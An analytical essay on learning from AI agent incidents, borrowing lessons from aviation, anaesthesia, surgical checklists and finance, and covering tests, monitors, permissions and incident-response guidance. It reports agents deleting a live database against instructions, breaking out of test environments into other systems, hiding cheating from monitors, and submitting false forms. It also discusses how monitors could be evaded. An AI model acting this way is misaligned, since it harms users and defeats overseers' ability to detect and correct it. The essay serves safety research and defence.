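Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its customer records and gives it access to the live database. The company could protect the records in several ways:

| Strength | Kind of fix | Example | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Remove the hazard | The agent works on a copy and has no route to the live database | Somebody leaves the live password in a file the agent can read |
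| Strong | Make the error impossible | The database refuses delete commands from the agent's account | The agent overwrites the records with blanks |
| Medium | Limit the damage | Deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days | Nobody misses them for 31 days |
| Medium | Catch the error | A person must approve any command that changes more than 100 records | The person approves without reading |
| Weak | Warn | The tool displays "live database" before each command | The agent carries on |
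| Weak | Instruct or retrain | The developer adds "never delete live data" to the instructions, or trains the model on similar cases | The agent doesn't apply the lesson to a new situation |

Hospitals use a similar ranking from the Department of Veterans Affairs. It puts equipment that blocks a wrong action near the top, checklists and extra staff in the middle, and warnings, new policies and training at the bottom. The ranking rests more on reasoning about how people behave than on trials that compare different kinds of fix. It also ignores the drawbacks of each fix. For example, removing an agent's access to the live database prevents it from deleting the database, but also from updating a customer's address.

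Weak fixes take little effort, and they can cover situations that nobody foresaw when setting the permissions. They are a poor choice when somebody has already tried them. The user whose database Replit's agent deleted had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, so one more instruction would probably have added little. Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, which is one of the strong fixes at the top of the table.

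### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. In 1997 the government, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to achieve it. An article in AeroSafety World (2007) by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes the team's method:

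1. Analysts took one type of accident, such as a crew flying a working aircraft into the ground. They chose well-documented cases and wrote out the chain of events in each.
2. They proposed fixes for every problem in the chain and scored how effective each would be. Ten accident reports produced 106 possible fixes.
3. A separate group asked whether each fix was technically possible, affordable, practical, quick enough, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public. The 106 fixes became eight projects.
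4. A permanent group weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk.
5. Members carried out the projects voluntarily, and the permanent group tracked their progress.

The permanent group also compared costs with benefits, and the team dropped expensive proposals that would have added little safety. By late 2007, it estimated that its projects had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73%, at a cost of $540 million over 13 years. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives a better-known figure, an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008.

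#### What caused the 83% fall

The FAA credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so it doesn't attribute the whole 83% to the team. In *Safer Skies*, the pilots' union ALPA was also unsure whether the improvement came from joint projects like the team's or from other efforts, such as conferences on corporate culture and fatigue.

The 73% estimate can't settle the question, because it depends on experts' judgments about past accidents. If they thought a terrain alarm would have given a crew that hit a mountain a 90% chance of avoiding it, they could credit the alarm with removing 90% of that accident's risk. The experts also belonged to the organisation whose success they were measuring.

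Chance may also have helped. The team began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely whatever it did, although its original baseline covered ten years and not just the bad run. Fatal airline accidents are also too rare to give a steady measure. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents in 23 years, with a combined fatality risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads of people. That averages about 0.6 planeloads a year, so one crash that killed everyone on board would exceed the average annual total.

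But there is also evidence that the team made a difference. According to TR News, the worldwide rate of accidents that destroyed an airliner had stayed near 1.4 per million flights for ten years before the work began, so the later American improvement probably didn't just continue a long decline. The team also worked on the right problems. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the wider government initiative addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997. The team very likely deserves a substantial share of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

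#### The terrain alarms that pilots stopped trusting

The evidence is better for single hazards. Terrain warning systems alert a crew when its aircraft is too close to the ground, as the TWA airliner was before it hit the mountain in Virginia in 1974. The FAA says these systems are among the technologies that have virtually eliminated the risk of such accidents on American passenger airlines.

Voluntary reports then showed that the alarms sometimes sounded when pilots saw no danger, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to them. Analysts used pooled airline data to find the conditions that set off the false alarms, and the team adopted two further fixes. Reports of nuisance alerts then fell. If the reporting system had not kept running after the first fix, the industry might have learned of the problem only from a crash.

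The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that regulations now require American airlines to assess whether their safety controls work once installed, look for new hazards and correct what falls short.

### Anaesthesia

In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues published a study of preventable mishaps in anaesthesia that used a version of Flanagan's critical incident technique. In 47 interviews at one teaching hospital, anaesthetists described 359 incidents, such as breathing tubes that came loose, gas flows changed by accident and mixed-up syringes. Human error played a part in 82% of the incidents, while outright equipment failure accounted for 14%. Cooper's group also found that poor equipment design led to many of the human errors.

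Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985. The standards required an anaesthetist to stay with the patient throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use continuous monitoring that would reveal a disconnected breathing tube. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards the following year. Manufacturers also built machines that would not deliver a gas mixture with too little oxygen, which was a stronger fix.

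John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, later counted the serious accidents that anaesthesia alone had caused among relatively healthy patients. He found ten among about 757,000 patients before the standards and one among about 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by more than two-thirds, but with only eleven accidents in total, a split at least this favourable would happen by chance about one time in five even if the standards had made no difference.

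A Danish trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Staff with the clip detected low oxygen 19 times as often, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death. The trial couldn't show that the clip saved lives, partly because deaths from anaesthesia were already too rare for a difference to show up even among 20,000 patients.

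Most specialists believe that anaesthesia became much safer. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that the death rate had fallen more than tenfold, to about one in 200,000 or lower. Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002, reporting about one anaesthesia-related death in 13,000 at the hospitals he studied. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of an anaesthesia-related death, a problem that also makes airline accident rates hard to compare.

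### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. A team reads the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and their colleagues published a study of a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were watching.

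In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues repeated the comparison in Ontario, where the government had required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. They examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, covering the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance, and the complication rate barely changed. With so many operations, the study would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths.

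Both studies may be right. Ontario's death rate was already half that of the eight hospitals, so a checklist had less room to lower it. The eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their teams, whereas Ontario's had to adopt a checklist. The Ontario hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a completed form is poor evidence that a fix is working, because a nurse can tick all the boxes without anybody pausing to speak.

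A trial in two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, used a better design. The researchers randomized the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist, so departments still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, with no clear change in deaths. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but it is unlikely to halve deaths everywhere.

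### Limits and halts in finance

In November 2010, six months after a sudden crash in share prices, the SEC adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must check each order before it goes out, and block it if it would exceed a set credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. This check doesn't rely on a trader being alert enough to notice the error.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost the money in 2012, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected that limit to the system sending the orders. A developer could make the same mistake by writing a spending limit into an agent's instructions without building it into the payment tool.

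Exchanges can also stop the whole market. The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% triggered four halts in March 2020. An industry group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

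A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt at 5% and a full stop at 7%. The market hit both on the first day and again three days later, and the authorities then abandoned the scheme. Because the thresholds were so close, investors may have rushed to sell after the first halt for fear of being locked in by the second. A halt for AI agents could have a similar fault if agents worked faster or cut more corners as a shutdown approached, so developers should test for that.

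### What an AI incident can become

Developers can respond to an agent's failure by adding a test or a monitor, or by changing the agent's permissions or training. A deleted database, as in the Replit case, could lead to all four.

#### A repeatable test

Software engineers have long turned each bug into a test that fails on the old version and passes on the repaired one. The same approach works for an agent, with some additions because agents vary from run to run:

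1. Rebuild the situation as it stood just before the decisive error, with the same instructions and permissions but an imitation database.
2. Judge the result by what remains in the database, not by what the agent reports.
3. Run the old version many times. If it never deletes anything, the test has failed to reproduce the problem.
4. Write variants that keep the cause but change the details. The freeze might appear in an email, or the agent might have a script that deletes data as a side effect.
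5. Hide some variants from the people working on the fix.
6. Run the repaired version on every variant, and on jobs where it should delete something.

Suppose the old agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 runs. The developer adds a sentence about code freezes to its instructions, and the failures drop to zero. On a hidden variant, where the manager writes "please leave everything alone until Monday", the agent still deletes the database in 24 of 100 runs. The new sentence made the agent respond to the words "code freeze" but did little to fix the cause of the deletions. A developer who ran only the original test would have thought the problem was solved.

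Published tests also become less reliable over time. Once a catalogue has described an incident in detail, the description can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then pass the test because it was trained on the answer. The range of tests matters too. A set like InjecAgent, in which every case involves an attacker, would not contain this incident.

#### A permission change

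That same afternoon, the company can remove the agent's permission to delete records. This is usually the best first step because it works even if nobody yet understands the error. But it protects only that company, because other customers' agents are unchanged.

An agent may also regain permissions if the restriction gets in the way of ordinary work and a busy employee lends it a more powerful account. Removing an agent's own access may not be enough either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face used login details that other people had accidentally exposed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern from NIST's workshop, that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and connected services.

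#### A monitor

A monitor checks the agent's commands or reasoning text and raises an alert. It can detect behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, but it has the same problem as the terrain alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves a harmful deletion. A monitor that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will produce about 100 false alarms for every real one, and staff will soon start to dismiss its alerts.

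Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. A monitor that can pause the agent automatically is therefore much stronger than one that sends emails like the 97 that Knight ignored.

#### A training change

A developer can train a model on examples of a failure and replace every copy it runs within days, whereas retraining the staff of a large hospital takes months and misses some people. No older industry has had a comparable way to correct an error, and this is a great advantage if the lesson drawn from the failure is right.

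If the lesson is wrong, every copy of the model learns it too. A model trained to avoid deleting data might refuse a customer's lawful request to erase her records. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the original problem. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming. Nobody would choose that training as a repair, but the experiment shows that training on a narrow task can have broad effects.

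Training can also hide a failure instead of removing it, as happened with the models that learned to conceal their cheating. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning text would then lose its evidence of the failure. Developers should therefore rerun all their old tests after a training change, including those for unrelated failures, and keep the permission change in place while they do so.

### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

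The American guidance of October 2026 covers the whole response to a control incident. National Law Review sets out its ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Limit each agent's access, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and expect it to find weaknesses |
| Prepare | 2. Prepare staff and procedures | Assess risks before each run, hold drills, score severity and use outside auditors |
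| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define what each agent may do, then watch the model, its software and the network |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Attack the monitors on purpose and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence | Keep logs, model weights and rejected tool calls, and have people verify the key facts |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
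| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | Meet the conditions for restarting |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then report control incidents and near misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details as early as is feasible, where appropriate |

The first practice belongs near the top of the ranking of fixes because it limits what an agent can do even when nobody is watching. The drills in the second practice can be simple. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which staff handle a fictional AI failure.

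Under the fifth practice, an organisation that uses AI models to check its findings should include some from outside the model family it is investigating. This helps guard against common-cause failure. It would have applied to the Hugging Face investigation, where one of the models involved in the attack also analysed the transcripts.

TechRadar points out that the guidance's monitoring advice lists the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other companies' systems. Stopping an agent does not cancel a token it has already obtained. The guidance calls for developers to revoke only the credentials they control, so an affected company has to find and cancel the rest itself.

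#### Conditions for restarting agents

The seventh practice is the most demanding. Before agents resume work after an incident, the operator should:

- rebuild the model's weights, software and tool settings from copies it has verified;
- repair the weaknesses the agents exploited, or report them to whoever can;
- confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanism all work;
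- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it;
- record the decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted, and prepare a report on the incident.

The Vanguard USA adds that runs should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. That makes it harder for an on-call engineer to restart a dangerous test alone at night.

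For incidents during training, the guidance recommends "training-safe recovery", meaning recovery that does not reward the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if agents earned high scores by breaking out of a test, the developer should not train the next version on those runs.

The replay is a good idea, but it has the weaknesses of any test built from one incident. One replay without a failure proves little if the old system failed only occasionally. A replay also shows only that the agents can't use the old route. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within a day of the July restart, although replaying the first break-in might well have given a reassuring result. Before restarting, an operator should also let testers attack the new controls in any way they like.

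Strict conditions can encourage operators to shut down too much or not to admit an incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Operators with good records of which agents share a model, tool or password can stop just the agents at risk.

### What laboratories say they changed

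The developers involved in the 2026 incidents have announced changes that vary widely in strength. OpenAI's repair of the shared service removed a known hazard, while its 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert is a rule for staff.

The 30-minute rule is the most interesting of these changes because it reverses the default, so staff who are still unsure when the time runs out should pause the activity. An automatic pause would be stronger because staff could still misjudge an alert or ignore the rule.

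Anthropic's two responses to the false homicide tip also differ in strength. Stopping the automated test removed the hazard, but the value of the check Anthropic added for future tests depends on what it covers. A check for forms on police websites would have missed the 20 visa applications, while a technical block on submitting any form to a live site would have prevented both the tip and the applications.

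A strong fix can turn out to be weak. For example, Trajectory Labs used a copy of Epoch AI's website, which should have removed the hazard, but the agents could still reach the original.

No laboratory appears to have published failure rates from before and after its changes, and a count of disclosures can't replace them. GovAI has proposed that someone check developers' repairs, but this would help only if the checker also saw these rates.

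### Has any AI catalogue reduced failures?

No published study appears to show that an AI incident catalogue has reduced failures in real use. The closest evidence comes from tests. For example, two multi-agent systems scored higher after repairs guided by MAST. Those results concern a few benchmark tasks and don't show whether a company that reads a public register has fewer incidents than one that doesn't.

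The registers contain many responses to incidents but little about their results. Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893 of them. Their categories cover what an organisation did but not whether the failure happened again. Journalists usually write about an incident within days, long before anyone could know whether the response worked.

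Methods for checking whether fixes work are still at an early stage. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, where participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. In The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025), an air-safety researcher proposes an AI body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which would pool data from companies and from a "report" button on every AI product. Such a body could track whether fixes work, which no register now does, but it would need data that companies have so far not shared.

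Developers could run better experiments than hospitals can. They can give the old and the repaired agent the same tasks at the same time. They can also choose at random which customers get the repair first, as the Norwegian researchers did with surgical departments. But they would need many runs to detect a change in rare incidents. Suppose an agent causes a serious incident once in 10,000 runs and a fix halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 470,000 runs of each version. The old version would cause about 47 incidents and the repaired one about 24.

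Few companies could do that many runs, or would want to knowingly leave half their customers with the faulty agent. They could instead count a more common near miss, such as a delete command that the database refuses. If the old agent sends one such command in every 100 runs, about 4,700 runs of each version would be enough to detect whether the new agent halves that rate. The developer should first check that refused commands are a fair guide to serious incidents.

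## Judging which practices carry over to AI agents

The US Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential programme for reporting near misses, modelled on NASA's system for pilots and also run by NASA, but it was far less successful. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought it didn't work. Part of the difference is probably that pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement, whereas railway workers could use their programme only if their employer had joined.

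Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals made another kind of mistake by copying aviation's forms and databases without the decades of routine investigation behind them. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the English health service's national system, although hospitals could count most falls more easily in other ways. In aviation, a report is mainly a reason to investigate. The Health Care Blog adds that aviation doesn't need a reporting system to learn of crashes, because they appear on the news. Many agent failures, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, are as easy to miss as a hospital's.

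### A test for borrowed practices

Judging whether a practice carries over starts with identifying the condition that made it work in its home industry. The next step is to check whether the AI system and the company that runs it meet that condition. If they don't, somebody has to create the condition or adapt the practice to work without it.

| Practice | What made it work | Do AI agents and their developers meet the condition? | What to borrow |
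|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | The recipient can't punish anyone, and the person who reports gains something | Mostly not. Companies report on themselves, and no public body plays NASA's part | A channel to an independent public body that employees can use without permission |
| Recorders | They run automatically, the crew can't edit them, and analysts read them | Partly. Traces can cover every run, but developers can delete them and agents may tamper with them | Logs that the agent can't reach, with a minimum storage time and regular sampling |
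| Part-by-part analysis | Parts fail in a few known ways and stay the same | Not for the model, but more nearly for its tools and permissions | A review of each step, tool and permission, without precise failure rates |
| Independent investigation | Investigators have a legal right to the evidence | No. They need the developer's invitation | The legal powers as well as the outside experts |
| Shared fixes | Many airlines fly the same aircraft, and a regulator can order them all to repair it | Partly. A developer can update every copy it runs, but nobody can recall a downloaded model | Shared tests and limits on tools, which work with any model |

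Recorders are the easiest of the five to borrow. According to The Conversation, airlines now analyse recorder data from ordinary flights and can see that runway approaches are becoming too fast before anybody crashes. AI developers already hold the equivalent data. But Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which supports GovAI's recommendation that the law specify what developers must preserve.

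Independence is harder to arrange. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation's reporting works because airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. Otherwise operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators use them for political ends. The American government may be about to combine two of these roles. Hoefer writes that the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing how laboratories report incidents to the government. If the unit that oversees developers also receives their reports, developers will be in the same position as the pilots who were wary of confessing to the FAA in 1975.

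Five differences between AI and the older industries affect several rows of the table at once.

### Developers mostly don't share the danger

A pilot who reports a confusing chart may have to fly with it the next day, but when a Claude model invented a murder tip, any harm would have fallen on people in Philadelphia rather than its developer. Developers do face some of the risk, since agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and a global catastrophe would hurt their staff too. But each developer also loses business if it slows down alone. According to The Conversation, members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety. AI developers have no such agreement, and Wei and Heim think that competition may discourage them from sharing information.

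Medicine shows that people who don't share the danger can still learn from failures. Surgeons don't face their patients' risks, but hospitals still report serious events because laws and accrediting bodies require it. However, according to *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, reviews have consistently found little evidence that hospital reporting systems made patients safer.

Laws on data breaches offer a better precedent. A company that loses its customers' data bears little of the loss from the fraud that follows. Wei and Heim cite research that found identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average in American states that required companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches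 fell by 13.1%.

A law can therefore give companies a reason to care about other people's losses, if its wording is clear. The EU's requirement to report AI incidents may not yet be clear enough. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and suggests that uncertainty about the requirement's scope may be part of the reason.

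*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where staff came to accept warning signs as normal. It concedes that people working on AI safety are much more aware of this danger than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. That awareness is an advantage only if it changes decisions, and OpenAI's on-call staff still let a dangerous test continue.

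### Models change faster than aircraft

The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, and airlines still buy new versions of it. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a careful record of its failures can soon describe a model nobody uses. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) similarly notes that audits before release have to keep up with rapidly changing capabilities. It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in an AI system than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

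But aviation also began with fast-changing designs and poor data. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke apart over the Mediterranean in early 1954, and neither carried a flight recorder. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. Repeated flights had weakened the crashed planes in the same way. Other manufacturers used this finding in aircraft of quite different design.

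An entry in an AI incident catalogue can stay useful after a model is replaced if it describes something that changes slowly. For example, the next model will also find login details that somebody left exposed, and staff will also be tempted to dismiss its alerts. An entry that records only that a particular model misread a particular table will be of little use a year later.

The comparison with early aviation fails because AI agents reach far more people. Airlines had only about twenty Comets and could ground them all. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent system, released in September 2026, quickly reached more than four million users. The aviation industry learned its early lessons while few people flew. AI developers could do the same by giving a new agent to a small group first and waiting for incidents before expanding access,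 but they would lose customers.

### Agents can work around their controls

The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for ways past their restrictions, which a hydraulic pump doesn't do when a valve is closed. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to prevent this. When a kind of incident stops appearing in a catalogue, the fix may have worked, or the agents may have found a route that the monitors don't cover.

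Banks have long dealt with opponents like this. After British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the 2000s, criminals found it harder to use counterfeit cards in British shops and turned to online and telephone fraud. Banks must also watch their own staff. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, had previously worked in a department that checked trades, and he used that knowledge to hide positions that cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008. He had also taken very little holiday. American regulators advise banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, because a hidden scheme often comes to light when somebody else does the work.

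A developer could similarly hand an agent's unfinished task, without warning, to a different model or a person to check whether the work matches the agent's account of it. The developer should also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

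Finance offers less help with deterrence. The threat of dismissal or prison gives traders a reason to behave honestly, but nobody knows how to deter a model that runs in thousands of copies. Banks also keep their fraud-detection rules secret. If an AI catalogue explained exactly how a monitor caught an agent, later models trained on the text could learn to avoid detection. It is safer to publish the incident's cause and the change in permissions, and to share detection details only with people who run monitors.

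### Agents have no fixed list of uses

*Developing Healthcare Team Observations for Patient Safety (HTOPS)* contrasts airliners, which have similar layouts and small crews, with healthcare, where many professions work in homes, clinics, wards and operating theatres. Researchers who tried to sort healthcare events into aviation's categories of threat and error found the categories too simple. Agents resemble healthcare more than aviation in the variety of their settings. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026, about half of the agents people downloaded were built for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

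Medicine's experience suggests dividing the work into narrower problems. Nobody could list everything that happens in a hospital, but anaesthetists could list the ways a breathing tube comes loose and buy monitors that detect it. The operator of a general agent can likewise identify the few actions that do serious damage, such as paying money, deleting records or submitting official forms. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. A block on placing orders works regardless of the agent's task.

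Controls on single actions can't catch harm that comes from many permitted actions together. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another, and American shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites this case and a German one, in which pricing algorithms at competing petrol stations pushed prices up without explicit agreement. It criticises the EU's draft guidelines on serious incidents for assuming a single system with a single culprit. Exchanges can halt a whole market when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt every agent bidding for the same goods. A catalogue can at least let one entry name several systems and record how they affected one another.

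### The worst harm may have no precedent

A catalogue of deleted databases and bogus forms may help people understand what could cause a catastrophe that has never happened. Barach and Small (2000) argue in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* that the same patterns of causes precede near misses and real harm, and that the outcome depends only on whether something allows a recovery. Near misses are also far more common than harmful events, happening up to 300 times as often according to an estimate cited by Wei and Heim.

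Almost every step of the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of American nuclear power, had happened before without the same damage. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and its operators found the open valve within about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned in a memo that other operators could make the same mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

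This works only for near misses related to the disasters the catalogue is meant to prevent. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and falls have little to do with explosions, and an agent's arithmetic mistakes probably have little to do with whether agents could evade human control. A catalogue meant to warn of catastrophe should prioritise escapes from test environments, tampering with monitors and unauthorised copying of credentials, even when they do no damage.

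Some catastrophes may also happen without near misses. A model can't nearly succeed at an attack beyond its abilities, but a later model might succeed on its first attempt. A model that behaved well until it could get away with behaving badly would produce no incidents to record before then. An empty category in an incident catalogue should therefore never count as evidence that the danger is small. For these cases, developers need tests of what a model can do, and analyses such as STPA that start from the loss to prevent.

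### Vulnerability disclosure and drug monitoring

Two other reporting systems fit some features of AI better than aviation's does. One is vulnerability disclosure, which software companies use. A researcher who finds a weakness reports it privately to the software's maker, which usually has a fixed time, often 90 days, to repair it. The weakness then gets a public identifier and a list of the affected versions, and users install the repair.

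This system was built for products that change every few weeks, so it handles rapid replacement better than aviation's methods do. It also records weaknesses before anybody has exploited them. It doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, because the researcher can publish when the deadline passes, and this partly makes up for the fact that developers don't share the danger.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that software vulnerability reporting suits agents. When a model uses access it should not have reached, he says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". That is true in many cases, but Microsoft did issue an identifier for the weakness that let a hidden email make Copilot leak data, and fixed it on its own servers. Krell's point applies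 better to the visa applications, where no line of code made the model switch from a broken practice form to the real one. A catalogue could still give that behaviour an identifier and publish a test for it. The entry would then record how often each new model failed the test, instead of marking the behaviour as repaired.

Medicine regulators use a different method to find side effects that trials missed. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports to a central office, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch programme. They need only suspect that a product caused the harm. Analysts then look for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. They can do this without knowing how many people used the product.

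Suppose a central office has 200 reports about one shopping agent, and 20 of them (10%) concern wrong payments. Reports about all other agents number 5,000, of which 100 (2%) concern wrong payments:

reporting ratio = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

A common rule is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases, usually with a statistical test as well. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, not an estimate of risk. If 800 more customers complained that the shopping agent was slow, wrong payments would fall to 2% of its reports and the ratio to 1, even though the agent's payments were no more accurate. A news story about wrong payments could likewise raise the ratio without any change in accuracy.

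Drug monitoring handles open-ended use better than aviation or vulnerability disclosure, because doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes and in combinations that nobody tested. It is best at finding rare and distinctive harms. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market for five years, until a controlled trial confirmed in 2004 that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are so common that few doctors would have suspected the drug. An agent that slightly raised the rate of ordinary bookkeeping mistakes could also escape notice.

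Public forms alone would not be enough. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, supply 90% of the reports in the MedWatch database. Neither system deals with agents that hide what they do, so serious incidents would still need investigators with access to the traces. Drug monitoring is the better starting point for everyday failures of agents already in use, and vulnerability disclosure suits any weakness that a tester can reproduce.

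### Open models and agents already in use

All these systems depend on a company that can report on the product and repair it. No company can do this for open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, warns that nobody can contain these models after release and that others can retrain them to bypass their safeguards. The original developer never sees the traces and may not know that the altered model exists.

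In a policy memo for New York State, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting rules concentrate too much on the largest developers. They point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which open models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by their training cost and computing power, so it can miss a small model with dangerous tools. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has, and would extend reporting to the whole supply chain. Their case is strong because a modest model with access to a company's bank account can do more immediate damage than a far more capable one that can only answer questions.

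New York has taken a small step in this direction. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that members of the public, as well as developers, will be able to report critical safety incidents. But they must explain why the event meets the law's definition, which is too narrow to cover an agent deleting a shopkeeper's files.

People also tend not to take their complaints to the government. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. The first duty to report should therefore fall on the business that offers or runs the agent. It hears the complaints, and it is usually the only party that has both the trace and a record of the agent's permissions. It may not know which model its supplier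 used, and its customers almost certainly won't. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center handles a similar problem by acting as a single point of contact for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passing each report to the right agency. An AI reporting centre could pass incident reports to the model's publisher, the maker of the tool and the company that hosted the agent.

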